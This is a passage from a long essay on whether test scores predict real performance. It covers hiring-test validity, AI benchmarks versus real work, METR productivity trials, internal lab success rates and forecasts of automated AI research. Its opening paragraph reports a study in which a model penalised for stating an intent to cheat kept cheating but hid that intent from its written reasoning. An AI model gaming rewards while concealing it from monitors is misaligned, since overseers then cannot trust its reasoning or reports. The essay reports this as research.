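Sackett and colleagues avoided the equivalent problem with cashiers by using records that the tills already kept. A company can likewise examine the logs of an agent's real work, including any written reasoning. But those records become less trustworthy if developers use them to reward or punish the model. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model during training whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

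## Whether test scores predict performance in real work

Personnel psychologists check a hiring test by comparing people's scores with how well they later do the job. A company tests its applicants, hires some, and asks supervisors to rate the new hires' work a year or two later. The correlation between the scores and the ratings is the test's *predictive validity*. AI developers have many test scores but much less evidence about how well those scores predict performance in real work.

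### Validating a hiring test

The raw correlation between test scores and supervisors' ratings usually understates how useful a test is. Noise in the ratings lowers the correlation, and so does *range restriction*, which occurs because the company has ratings only for the people it hired, who tend to have similar scores.

During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces sent 1,036 men to pilot training regardless of their scores on the selection tests. Thorndike reported the results in 1949. Across all the men, the combined test score correlated at 0.64 with success in training. Among the 136 who would have met the stricter standard adopted later in the war, the correlation was only 0.18, so a researcher who could study only those men might have concluded that the tests were nearly useless.

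Few employers would hire people who had failed a test in order to check it, so researchers estimate the effect instead. Suppose a test correlates at 0.50 with true performance among all applicants, and a company hires the half with the highest scores. Among those it hires, the correlation is about 0.33. If the supervisors' ratings have a reliability of 0.52, the researchers will observe only 0.24. They can work backwards by dividing by the square root of 0.52, which gives 0.33 again, and then correcting for range restriction:

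R = Ur ÷ √(1 + (U² − 1)r²)

Here r is the correlation among the people hired, R is the estimate for all applicants, and U is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of the people hired. In this example U is 1.66, which brings the estimate back to 0.50.

### Why the accepted figures fell

In 1998 Schmidt and Hunter published a summary of 85 years of such research, which became the standard reference on hiring methods. In 2022 Sackett, Zhang, Berry and Lievens revised the estimates, mostly downwards:

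| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Assessment centre | 0.37 | 0.29 |

The revision came mainly from the correction for range restriction. In most of the original studies, researchers tested current employees who had been hired by other means, so selection had not narrowed their scores much. Earlier reviewers corrected these studies as though the company had hired on the test. If the 0.24 in the example came from such a study, the right estimate would be about 0.33, and correcting it to 0.50 would overstate the test's validity by half. For some methods, newer collections of studies account for part of the fall.

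Oh, Le and Roth objected in 2023 that current employees are a selected group too. An employer that hires on interviews will indirectly favour people with high test scores if interview and test scores are related, and it may later fire or promote people for reasons also related to the test. The effect depends on how strong the relationship is. If a company hires the better half of its applicants on an interview that correlates at 0.3 with the test, its employees' test scores will be only 3% less spread out than the applicants'. At a correlation of 0.7, they will be 17% less spread out, compared with 40% if the company had hired on the test itself. Sackett and colleagues advise against making a correction without good evidence of how large it should be, so some of their estimates may be too low. But in 2023 Sackett and another group of researchers combined 113 studies of cognitive ability from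 this century and found a still lower figure, 0.22.

The revision noticeably affects a choice between two candidates. If scores and performance follow a bell curve, the candidate with the higher score on a cognitive ability test will be the better performer about 67% of the time at the old validity of 0.51, but only 60% at the revised 0.31. For a structured interview, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, the revised figure is 64%. This improvement over chance is valuable to a company that hires hundreds of people, but less so to a board choosing one.

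Structured interviews now lead this list, but these studies usually measure job performance by a supervisor's rating. A charming candidate may impress both the interviewer and the future boss without doing the job any better, which would make interviews, but not written tests, seem to predict performance better than they do.

### The equivalent study for AI agents

To validate a benchmark in the same way, researchers would score perhaps twenty models on it, give each the same real work for several months, and see whether the models with the best scores did the best work. No developer appears to have published such a study for long professional projects.

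Range restriction would be a problem for AI models too, because companies mostly use the few at the top of the leaderboards. Their scores are close together, so a benchmark might not predict which of them will do better at real work, even if it separates good models from bad ones. The problem is easier to fix for AI than for people, because a company can give a low-scoring model a sample of real work, throw away the failures and lose little apart from the effort of checking.

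The available evidence mostly concerns whether work that passes a test would be acceptable in practice. According to METR's *Notes*, the people who maintain the software projects in SWE-bench Verified would have rejected roughly half of the fixes by recent agents that had passed its tests. An agent scoring 60% might therefore produce an acceptable fix only about 30% of the time. But human programmers usually get comments on a rejected fix and try again, so agents might do better if they could do the same.

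A benchmark can also predict which models will do better at real work while misstating how well each will do. If every model's rate of acceptable fixes were half its score, the scores would rank the models correctly, but an employer who took them literally would expect twice as many acceptable fixes as the models delivered. Critics and defenders of AI benchmarks often misunderstand each other because one side is concerned with the level of performance and the other with the ranking or the trend.

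### Horizons from inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has begun to report how often its agents succeed on requests from its own researchers. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an AI classifier judges whether each request succeeded, and tasks are grouped by the estimated time a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If agents had succeeded on 40% of all tasks of that length (an invented figure), they would have completed fewer than 20% without help.

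The figures leave out requests whose outcome was unclear. If agents succeeded on 46 of 100 clear cases and another 50 were unclear, the true success rate could be anywhere from 31% to 64%.

OpenAI followed this up on 18 November with a second post under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the second post's best-known result, that agents now finish 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that results varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

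Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, although AI is automating some parts of it.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares OpenAI's and Google's internal results with METR's time horizons. Naam estimates the METR horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam concludes that charts based on benchmarks are "badly misleading" about what AI can do.

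In a second comparison, Naam converts the best index score as of 1 September to an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The first comparison's benchmark-based horizon is about 6.6 hours if it also uses 12 minutes for OpenAI.

OpenAI's ratio is four times higher in the second comparison because Naam compares OpenAI's internal results with the best model available anywhere. The first comparison uses each company's own models, so 33 and 41 are the fairer figures.

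### Whether the two horizons are comparable

Even the fairer figures compare quantities that differ in several ways, including whose working time they count. METR times people who are new to a codebase, but the engineers who maintained METR's own code were 5 to 18 times faster than newcomers. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's code, that difference alone could account for much of the factor of 33.

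Real requests also include some that nobody could complete, such as fixing a bug that doesn't exist. METR rightly tries to remove such tasks from its tests, but employers can't keep them out of real work. Naam lists them among the objections to the comparison, and they have a surprisingly large effect at an 80% success rate. If 15% of requests are impossible, whatever their length, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. On METR's usual curve, with a β of 1, it can do that only on tasks up to a quarter as long as its 80% horizon on possible tasks.

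The gap also seems smaller at a 50% success rate. A curve through OpenAI's two results, 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at about three hours, crosses 50% at roughly two hours. With a β of 1, the benchmark-based 80% horizon of 6.6 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 26 hours, about 12 times OpenAI's. This rough calculation suggests that agents in real work fail unexpectedly often on short tasks, and that Naam's ratio is so high partly because 80% is a demanding standard.

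An internal horizon also depends on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. By Udinmwen's figures, an agent would succeed on 52% of its tasks if half were checks on training runs and half were complex inference coding, but on 68% if four-fifths were checks. Its success rate could therefore rise without any change in the agent if researchers learned what it is good at and delegated more of that work.

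Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the 33-fold gap comes from differences in working speed and how much from impossible requests. If the first had a fivefold effect and the second a fourfold effect, together they would account for a factor of 20, but there is no reason to assume that they explain the whole gap. The failures are also still failures for the person who made the request. Naam is right that a company shouldn't treat a benchmark horizon as the length of task it can safely hand over, although the ratios don't show that METR has measured its own tasks wrongly.

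Naam's claim about growth is harder to answer. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly than an extension of METR's trend predicts. A fixed difference in working speed can't explain this, because it would leave the growth rate unchanged. One possible explanation is that researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve. OpenAI reports that staff now delegate more high-level and longer tasks. Even two tasks that would each take a person an hour can differ greatly in how clearly they are specified.

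OpenAI could test this explanation by saving a few hundred requests from June and giving them to each new model. If success on those requests rose quickly while the internal horizon barely moved, the researchers' growing ambitions would be keeping the horizon from rising faster. If success on them rose slowly too, benchmark gains would not be carrying over to the company's work.

Anthropic has not published comparable data, as Naam complains. The general rise in OpenAI's success rates between January and July is some evidence that better benchmark scores go with better work. It is weak evidence that the scores predict better work, because much else in AI also increased in those months, including OpenAI's spending on computing.

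### METR's productivity trials

METR has tried to measure the value of AI in real work more directly, by timing people's work with and without it. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

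That result describes the tools of early 2025 and is no longer a guide to what AI does for programmers. It still matters as a clear case of good test scores failing to predict a benefit at work, because models were already doing well on programming benchmarks at the time. The trial also showed how badly people can misjudge their own speed.

METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI reduced the time per task by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

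METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Withholding tasks from a trial can hide nearly all of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 20, but if the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial will show no benefit. As with range restriction in hiring, the researchers never see the cases that would have made the relationship obvious.

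METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. Some who took part worked on other things while an agent was running, so they had trouble saying how long a task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR now calls this way of running trials unreliable.

In a newer design, no one has to work without AI. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), participants had eight hours of active human time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

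METR set the task, so nobody could hold back the work that AI would help with most. But the 1.8 compares one model with another, so it isn't comparable to the 19% slowdown, which measured the effect of having AI. The 1.8 also counts only the hours people worked, not the time they spent waiting for the agent. The script's running time is easy to measure, so the newer model's advantage may not extend to work that depends on judgement.

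### Activity, releases and downloads

People can work faster without producing more of what their company wants. In 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Someone who measured only coding activity would therefore overestimate how much AI had increased the output of finished software.

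Besides programming, teams preparing a release have to decide what to build, review the code and test it with users. If coding made up 36% of the work and became 2.8 times as fast, while everything else stayed the same, releases would rise by 30%. Other explanations could fit the figures equally well. Each release might contain more than before, or much of the new code might be of little use. Downloads are even harder to interpret, because people have only so much time for new software, and a better program may just take users from another one.

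People also change what they do when some tasks start to take less time. METR distinguishes between AI's effect on the tasks people used to do, on the tasks they do now, and on the value of their work. For example, an analyst might use AI to cut an eight-hour report to six hours, then spend the other two making four charts that would have taken 20 hours by hand. The analyst is 1.3 times as fast on the old work and ten times as fast on the new. If nobody looks at the charts, the only gain is the two hours saved on the report, and the analyst spent those on the charts.

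METR (2026) asked technical workers about speed and value separately, defining value as whatever they, their team or their leadership would find valuable. The 349 respondents reported a median increase in value of 1.4 to 2 times. METR doubts the true increase is that large, and its first trial is a good reason for caution about self-reports.

AI companies' own figures mostly describe activity. In August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and its researchers were running more experiments than ever, though they also had more computing power. Epoch AI studied the code that engineers added to OpenAI's Codex project. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced work that three AI models estimated would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Large code changes aren't necessarily valuable,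 however.

The largest gap between levels of measurement comes from Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, cites informal reports from its staff of a roughly twelvefold speed-up from internal models, whereas METR found that the company's capabilities were advancing only about twice as fast as before. Cotra argues that the two figures are compatible:

1. Capabilities depend on computing power as well as on better methods. If computing power grows at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
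2. Researchers need computing power for experiments too. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or about four to nine times.
3. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the speed-up now has to be larger still, perhaps ten times.

The conclusion depends on the doubling it starts from. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. At 1.4, if better methods normally account for half to two-thirds of progress, Cotra's first two steps require only about a threefold speed-up in labour. A twelvefold speed-up would then look exaggerated, unless much of the extra work does little to improve the models.

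## What forecasts of automated professional work assume

Forecasters who want to know when AI will take over professional work often extend a measured trend until it reaches a level they consider sufficient. Applied to executives, a common version of the argument has four premises:

1. AI agents complete ever longer tasks.
2. The trend will continue.
3. Success on measured tasks tracks success in loosely specified professional work.
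4. The reliability that such work needs follows soon after agents succeed half the time.

Therefore, agents will do executive-level work by a stated date.

The forecast date comes from extrapolating the growth of an agent's time horizon. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and will be ready to run a company when its horizon reaches 2,000 hours, about a year of work. The horizon has to grow 50-fold, or 5.6 doublings. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, that takes until July 2028. At the older rate of one every seven months, it takes until early 2030. The 2,000-hour threshold is invented, and nobody knows the right number.

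### Longer tasks and a continuing trend

The first premise is the safest, though it depends on accurate measurement. Leaked answers and errors in human completion times can both inflate a time horizon. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's Joel Becker on how sensitive the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was to individual tasks. Adding or removing one might have changed it from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. But horizons have grown about 600-fold since GPT-4, which managed four-minute tasks in 2023. Even if the latest figure were three times too high, agents would still be completing far longer tasks than GPT-4 did.

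It is harder to say whether the trend will continue. In April 2026, Lee calculated that models would reach week-long tasks some time in 2027 if horizons kept doubling every six or seven months. GPT-6 Astra reached that length by November 2026, earlier than the older trend implied.

There is good reason to expect a slowdown eventually. *METR Time Horizons* argues that tenfold annual growth in the computing power used for reinforcement learning will probably end in 2026 or 2027, once it takes up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets. A developer that starts by using 1% of its budget for reinforcement learning and increases that amount tenfold each year would be using the equivalent of its whole original budget after two years. It could then sustain that pace only by buying computing power much faster. The slowdown hadn't appeared by November. The premise also assumes that difficulty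 will keep rising steadily with task length.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. Its scenario *AI 2027* described AI automating its own development during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. By November, the group thought AI was speeding up research as much as the scenario had expected it to five months later.

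### From measured tasks to professional judgement

The third premise depends on whether scores predict performance at work (predictive validity), and it is weakened if measures of that performance omit important parts of the job (criterion deficiency). The best support for it is that models have generally become more useful at work as their scores have improved, and that METR's staff have seen models get better at designing evaluations, a task no program can grade. But Lee points out that researchers lack good measures of how well AI does loosely specified work, partly because they struggle to judge how well people do it.

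Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan dispute this premise most directly in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. There is plenty of evidence for a gap, but it is harder to show that the gap is growing. Suppose an agent's time horizon on verifiable tasks rises from 4 hours to 40, while the average score experts give its business plans rises from 40 points to 60. Hours and points have no common scale, so these figures can't show whether the gap has widened. It would help to compare agents with human professionals on both kinds of work. If agents went from beating 30% of professionals to beating 90% on verifiable work, but only from 10% to 20% on open-ended work, the gap would clearly have grown.

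Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. This objection to the conclusion could hold even if all four premises were true. An agent might be able to run a division years before any board let it. Some of that delay would be inertia, but some would be reasonable, because a board that can't measure an agent's judgement has good reason to keep a person in charge.

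### How soon reliability follows

On METR's usual curve, with a β of 1, the fourth premise is more plausible than it first seems. An agent's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, so it would reach today's 50% horizon after two doublings, or about seven months at the recent rate. The 99% horizon is 1/99 of the 50% horizon, so it would take about two years at that rate, or nearly four years if each doubling took seven months.

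These forecasts assume that the curve holds at very high success rates, which would take a very large number of trials to check. They also assume that reliability improves along with accuracy, but Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy had risen much faster.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call forecasting from time horizons serviceable but say it has "huge weaknesses". They wanted to predict when an *Automated Coder* would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They don't know what time horizon an AI would need to reach this level, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

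If some finite horizon is enough, a wrong guess about its length has little effect on the forecast date. Raising the requirement in the opening example from 2,000 hours to 6,000 delays the date by about six months at the recent rate. The more serious possibility is that running a company requires something that longer tasks of the same kind never test. In that case, the calculation cannot give a date.

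### Forecasting from speed-ups

Lifland and colleagues now prefer to forecast from *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus one would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

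The current uplift is uncertain. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an internal survey, while METR's second productivity trial suggested 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, a starting uplift of 4 gives a forecast of September 2027, and 1.2 gives May 2029.

There are good reasons to distrust the survey. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, among other things, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a true fourfold speed-up across all the staff's work is very unlikely. The amount of code that Anthropic's contributors merge had risen eightfold, from which Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents alone at least double a researcher's output. This assumes that the new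 code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

The three forecasters combined uplift with time horizons and revenue. In August, they gave these dates for an Automated Coder, assuming that companies go as fast as they technically can:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
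| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Their medians are more than two years apart, although they share a model and much of their evidence. Individual forecasts also change a lot. Kokotajlo's median had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) updated their forecasts again on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all forecast that a *Superhuman AI Researcher* will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. A company with such an AI would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of reaching this point before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate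 all white-collar work, which would include executive work, will arrive before 2028.

Their methods give a range of dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher. The median is February 2027 when they adjust their main model to match METR's findings at Anthropic, but extending staff's self-reported speed-ups gives mid-2028. They warn that self-reports may be too optimistic and that their hurried analysis may contain errors. They say METR's report was their biggest single source of evidence.

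### AI research as a shortcut

Some forecasters expect AI to automate AI research first, and the automated researchers to then build systems that can do everything else. Their forecasts don't depend on agents getting steadily better at executive work.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to hold this view in 2026. Earlier that year, he would probably have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel (2026) expects AIs to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects AIs at least as good as the best experts in every field to follow "by 2030, but plausibly as early as next year".

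*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) agrees with the critics about current models, giving the example that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do the job of Patel's video editor. Patel's argument requires only that success at checkable work carry over to AI research. Patel's mind changed in large part because models went from struggling with school mathematics competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI companies need this less, because they want changes that make training more efficient, and a program can measure that by testing how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

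In a response to Patel's essay, Cindy Wu argues that the hard part is defining a measure that a model can't game, which is the criterion problem again. Patel answers that researchers could use many different measures, such as how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, and that real advances tend to show up in several at once. This answer is reasonable for learning ability but less convincing for executive work, because even an excellent learner can't learn from a factory's profits before the factory opens. It might learn enough from old cases, but nobody has tested this.

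Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI research will speed itself up so dramatically. In a *software-only singularity*, better AIs use a fixed supply of computing power more efficiently, which produces still better AIs, and the cycle repeats until years of progress take months. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 27 November 2026), Erdil calls such a singularity "10-20% likely" over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and considers full automation of AI research "slightly more likely than not in 2027". In the introduction, Patel gives Erdil's estimates as around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation.

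Erdil still expects progress, including AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store by next year. The disagreement is mostly about the second premise, especially whether the trend will reinforce itself. That depends largely on how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. If labour and experiments matter equally, as in Cotra's simple model, ten times the labour with the same computing power makes research about 3.2 times as fast (the square root of ten). If every idea needs a fixed amount of computing power to test, and researchers already use all they have, extra labour doesn't speed up research.

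### Claude's ratings of Claude's work

Evidence from inside AI companies could help settle this, but outsiders can check little of it. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

The rise is more informative than the level because, if the same model rated both months by the same rules, a general tendency to credit Claude too much would have affected both figures. Even if the rater doubled every share, the growth would still be from under 0.5% to 13%. But a model may give higher ratings to work that resembles its own, and there was far more of that work by August, so this bias could have inflated the rise.

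The word "leads" can also make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose, as an invented example, that Claude leads a task when it makes more than half of the decisions, and that its share of decisions varies between tasks in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. If its average share is 35%, it leads 0.6% of tasks. If the average rises to 46%, it leads 25%. An increase of only 11 percentage points in its average share of decisions therefore raises the share of tasks it leads about fortyfold.

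The estimate is therefore reasonable evidence that Anthropic's staff are delegating much more of their research. It does not show that Claude has the judgement to direct a quarter of that research, since people still supervise the work and may choose its goals. Anthropic could make the figure more convincing by having outside researchers rate a random sample of the records without knowing which month each came from.

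Forecasters already rely on these ratings. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated from Anthropic's figures on levels of automation and predicted a Superhuman AI Researcher in late 2027. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, used a similar method and predicted that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027. If the rater's standards drifted between February and August, that change would make both dates wrong.

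### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR's assessment of Anthropic is stronger evidence because outsiders did the rating. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the result probably doesn't reflect the team's hopes or expectations.

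METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence that the pace has doubled is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including uncertainty about the choice of method widens the range to between 1.1 and 2.9. METR gets a lower figure, 1.4, when it includes other developers' models. It says this may be because Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

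Outsiders can't fully reproduce even this part, because the case for a sustained acceleration relies on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace.

METR also guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Verifying this would require knowing how fast Anthropic would be improving its models without AI, which nobody can observe. Researchers face a similar difficulty when they estimate how much of a company's profits are due to its chief executive. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, says that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI.

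According to METR, Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help other developers move faster. Anthropic could not stop METR from disclosing that evidence had been redacted or which findings depended on that evidence. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but have to trust METR's judgement about what it contains.

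That judgement matters because under Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra describes it, the company crosses a threshold when AI plausibly makes overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one indicator implied 1.97. No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public wording made the result sound more certain than it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible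 that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic has conflicting incentives. A company that wants to reassure regulators might prefer a number below two, while one preparing to sell shares to the public might want to appear to be pulling ahead. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing such a sale. An outside rater is valuable partly because readers can't tell which way the company's own estimate is biased.

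Even if the doubling is exact, it applies to "well specified tasks", so it supports the first two premises much more than it supports the claim that agents can handle loosely specified work or do it reliably.

Lifland and colleagues, Patel, Cotra and Mowshowitz all cite METR's assessment, so their agreement that AI research is accelerating is weaker evidence than four independent judgements would be. Lifland and colleagues credited AI with 80% of METR's doubling, which gave a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even their most aggressive earlier forecast had given that less than a 4% chance. If they had applied the same 80% to METR's 1.4, they would have got about 1.3, the top of the range that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year.

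## Repeated trials, random assignment and gradual authority

Forecasters would need fewer assumptions if someone could directly measure how much a decision-maker adds. Economists have come closest with junior managers, by tracking the same manager across several teams or the same worker under several bosses.

### Four random teams per manager

Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2024), in *How Do You Identify A Good Manager?*, ran a laboratory experiment with 555 people at the University of Essex. Each team had a manager and two workers, who spent about 15 minutes together solving numerical, spatial and analytical problems. The team's score was its lowest score on the three kinds of problem, so a team with 20 points for numerical problems and 5 for spatial ones scored at most 5. The manager decided who worked on what and could change this at any time. Only the manager could see the team's score,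 but he or she had to ask the workers which kind of problem was holding it down.

The researchers isolated each manager's contribution in four steps:

1. They tested everyone individually on the same kinds of problem before the teams met.
2. They assigned each manager at random to four teams in succession, nearly always with new workers.
3. They used the individual test scores to predict each team's score, and subtracted the prediction from the actual score.
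4. They averaged the four differences for each manager.

For example, if a manager's four teams beat their predicted scores by 2, 1, 2 and 1 points, the manager's estimated contribution is the average, 1.5 points. Unusually cooperative workers could explain one of these results, but a manager is unlikely to get such workers by chance four times in a row.

A manager one standard deviation better than average raised a team's score by 0.23 standard deviations, which made a good manager almost twice as valuable as a good worker. Good managers also halved how often a team ended with someone still working on a kind of problem that could no longer raise the score, which happened in 16% of cases across all teams.

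The experiment is much better at showing that managers differ than at grading any one of them. The individual tests explained only about a tenth of the variation in team scores. With these figures, the formula used earlier for profit records gives a four-team average a reliability of about 0.2. Reaching 0.8 would take about 65 teams, or 16 hours of sessions. A company could arrange that for a trainee, whereas the chief executives in the earlier example would need a hundred years.

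### People who want to be in charge

Before the teamwork began, everyone rated how much they wanted to be a manager. In 20 of the 39 sessions, the researchers gave the job to the people who wanted it most, and in the other 19 they chose managers by lottery. Teams with self-nominated managers scored about 0.1 standard deviations lower than teams with lottery-chosen managers, after adjusting for differences in skill and background.

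The evidence that people who nominate themselves perform worse is weak, although the paper's abstract states it without qualification. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.23 standard deviations worse to 0.04 better, so there may be no difference. The result does make it unlikely that people who want the job are much better at it. This is a problem for boards, because few people become chief executives without wanting the job.

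Self-nominated managers tended to overrate their own performance, and those who described themselves as outgoing or politically skilled did worse than the rest. Among managers chosen by lottery, the only two measures that predicted success were a test of fluid intelligence and a game in which the player assigns fictional workers to tasks. The game closely resembles the manager's job in the experiment, so it might not predict success in other kinds of management.

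*How do you identify a good manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2026) checked this outside the laboratory. People who had done well in the experiment received more promotions in their careers. In a separate study of shop managers, skill tests predicted sales, and a one-standard-deviation rise in manager quality was associated with $4.1 million (25%) more in annual sales per shop. Some of that difference could be due to location, if the retailer gives its best managers the best shops.

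### Workers who change bosses

In *The Value of Bosses*, Lazear, Shaw and Stanton (2015) studied supervisors at a company that provides technology-based services. According to NBER's summary of the research, also titled *The Value of Bosses*, the economists estimated the daily productivity of 23,878 workers. Workers who change supervisors provide especially useful evidence of a supervisor's effect. If someone who handles 40 cases a day under one supervisor handles 44 under the next, a fixed difference in ability can't explain the rise. If most people who make the same move improve by a similar amount, the new supervisor is the likely cause.

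Replacing a supervisor from the bottom tenth with one from the top tenth raised a team's output by more than adding a tenth worker to a team of nine would. Workers with better bosses were also less likely to leave. But companies don't usually move workers at random. If this company tended to send people to a certain supervisor just as they finished their training, that supervisor would get credit for the training's effect on their output.

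Both studies depend on conditions that are absent at higher levels of management. In the studies, the work produces a countable result within minutes or a day, and many teams do the same job, so researchers can compare them. A chief executive has one top team, and its output on a single day means very little. Weidmann and colleagues deliberately chose the duties of middle managers, such as delegating and monitoring, and none of their managers had to decide what the team should produce.

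### Rerunning one decision

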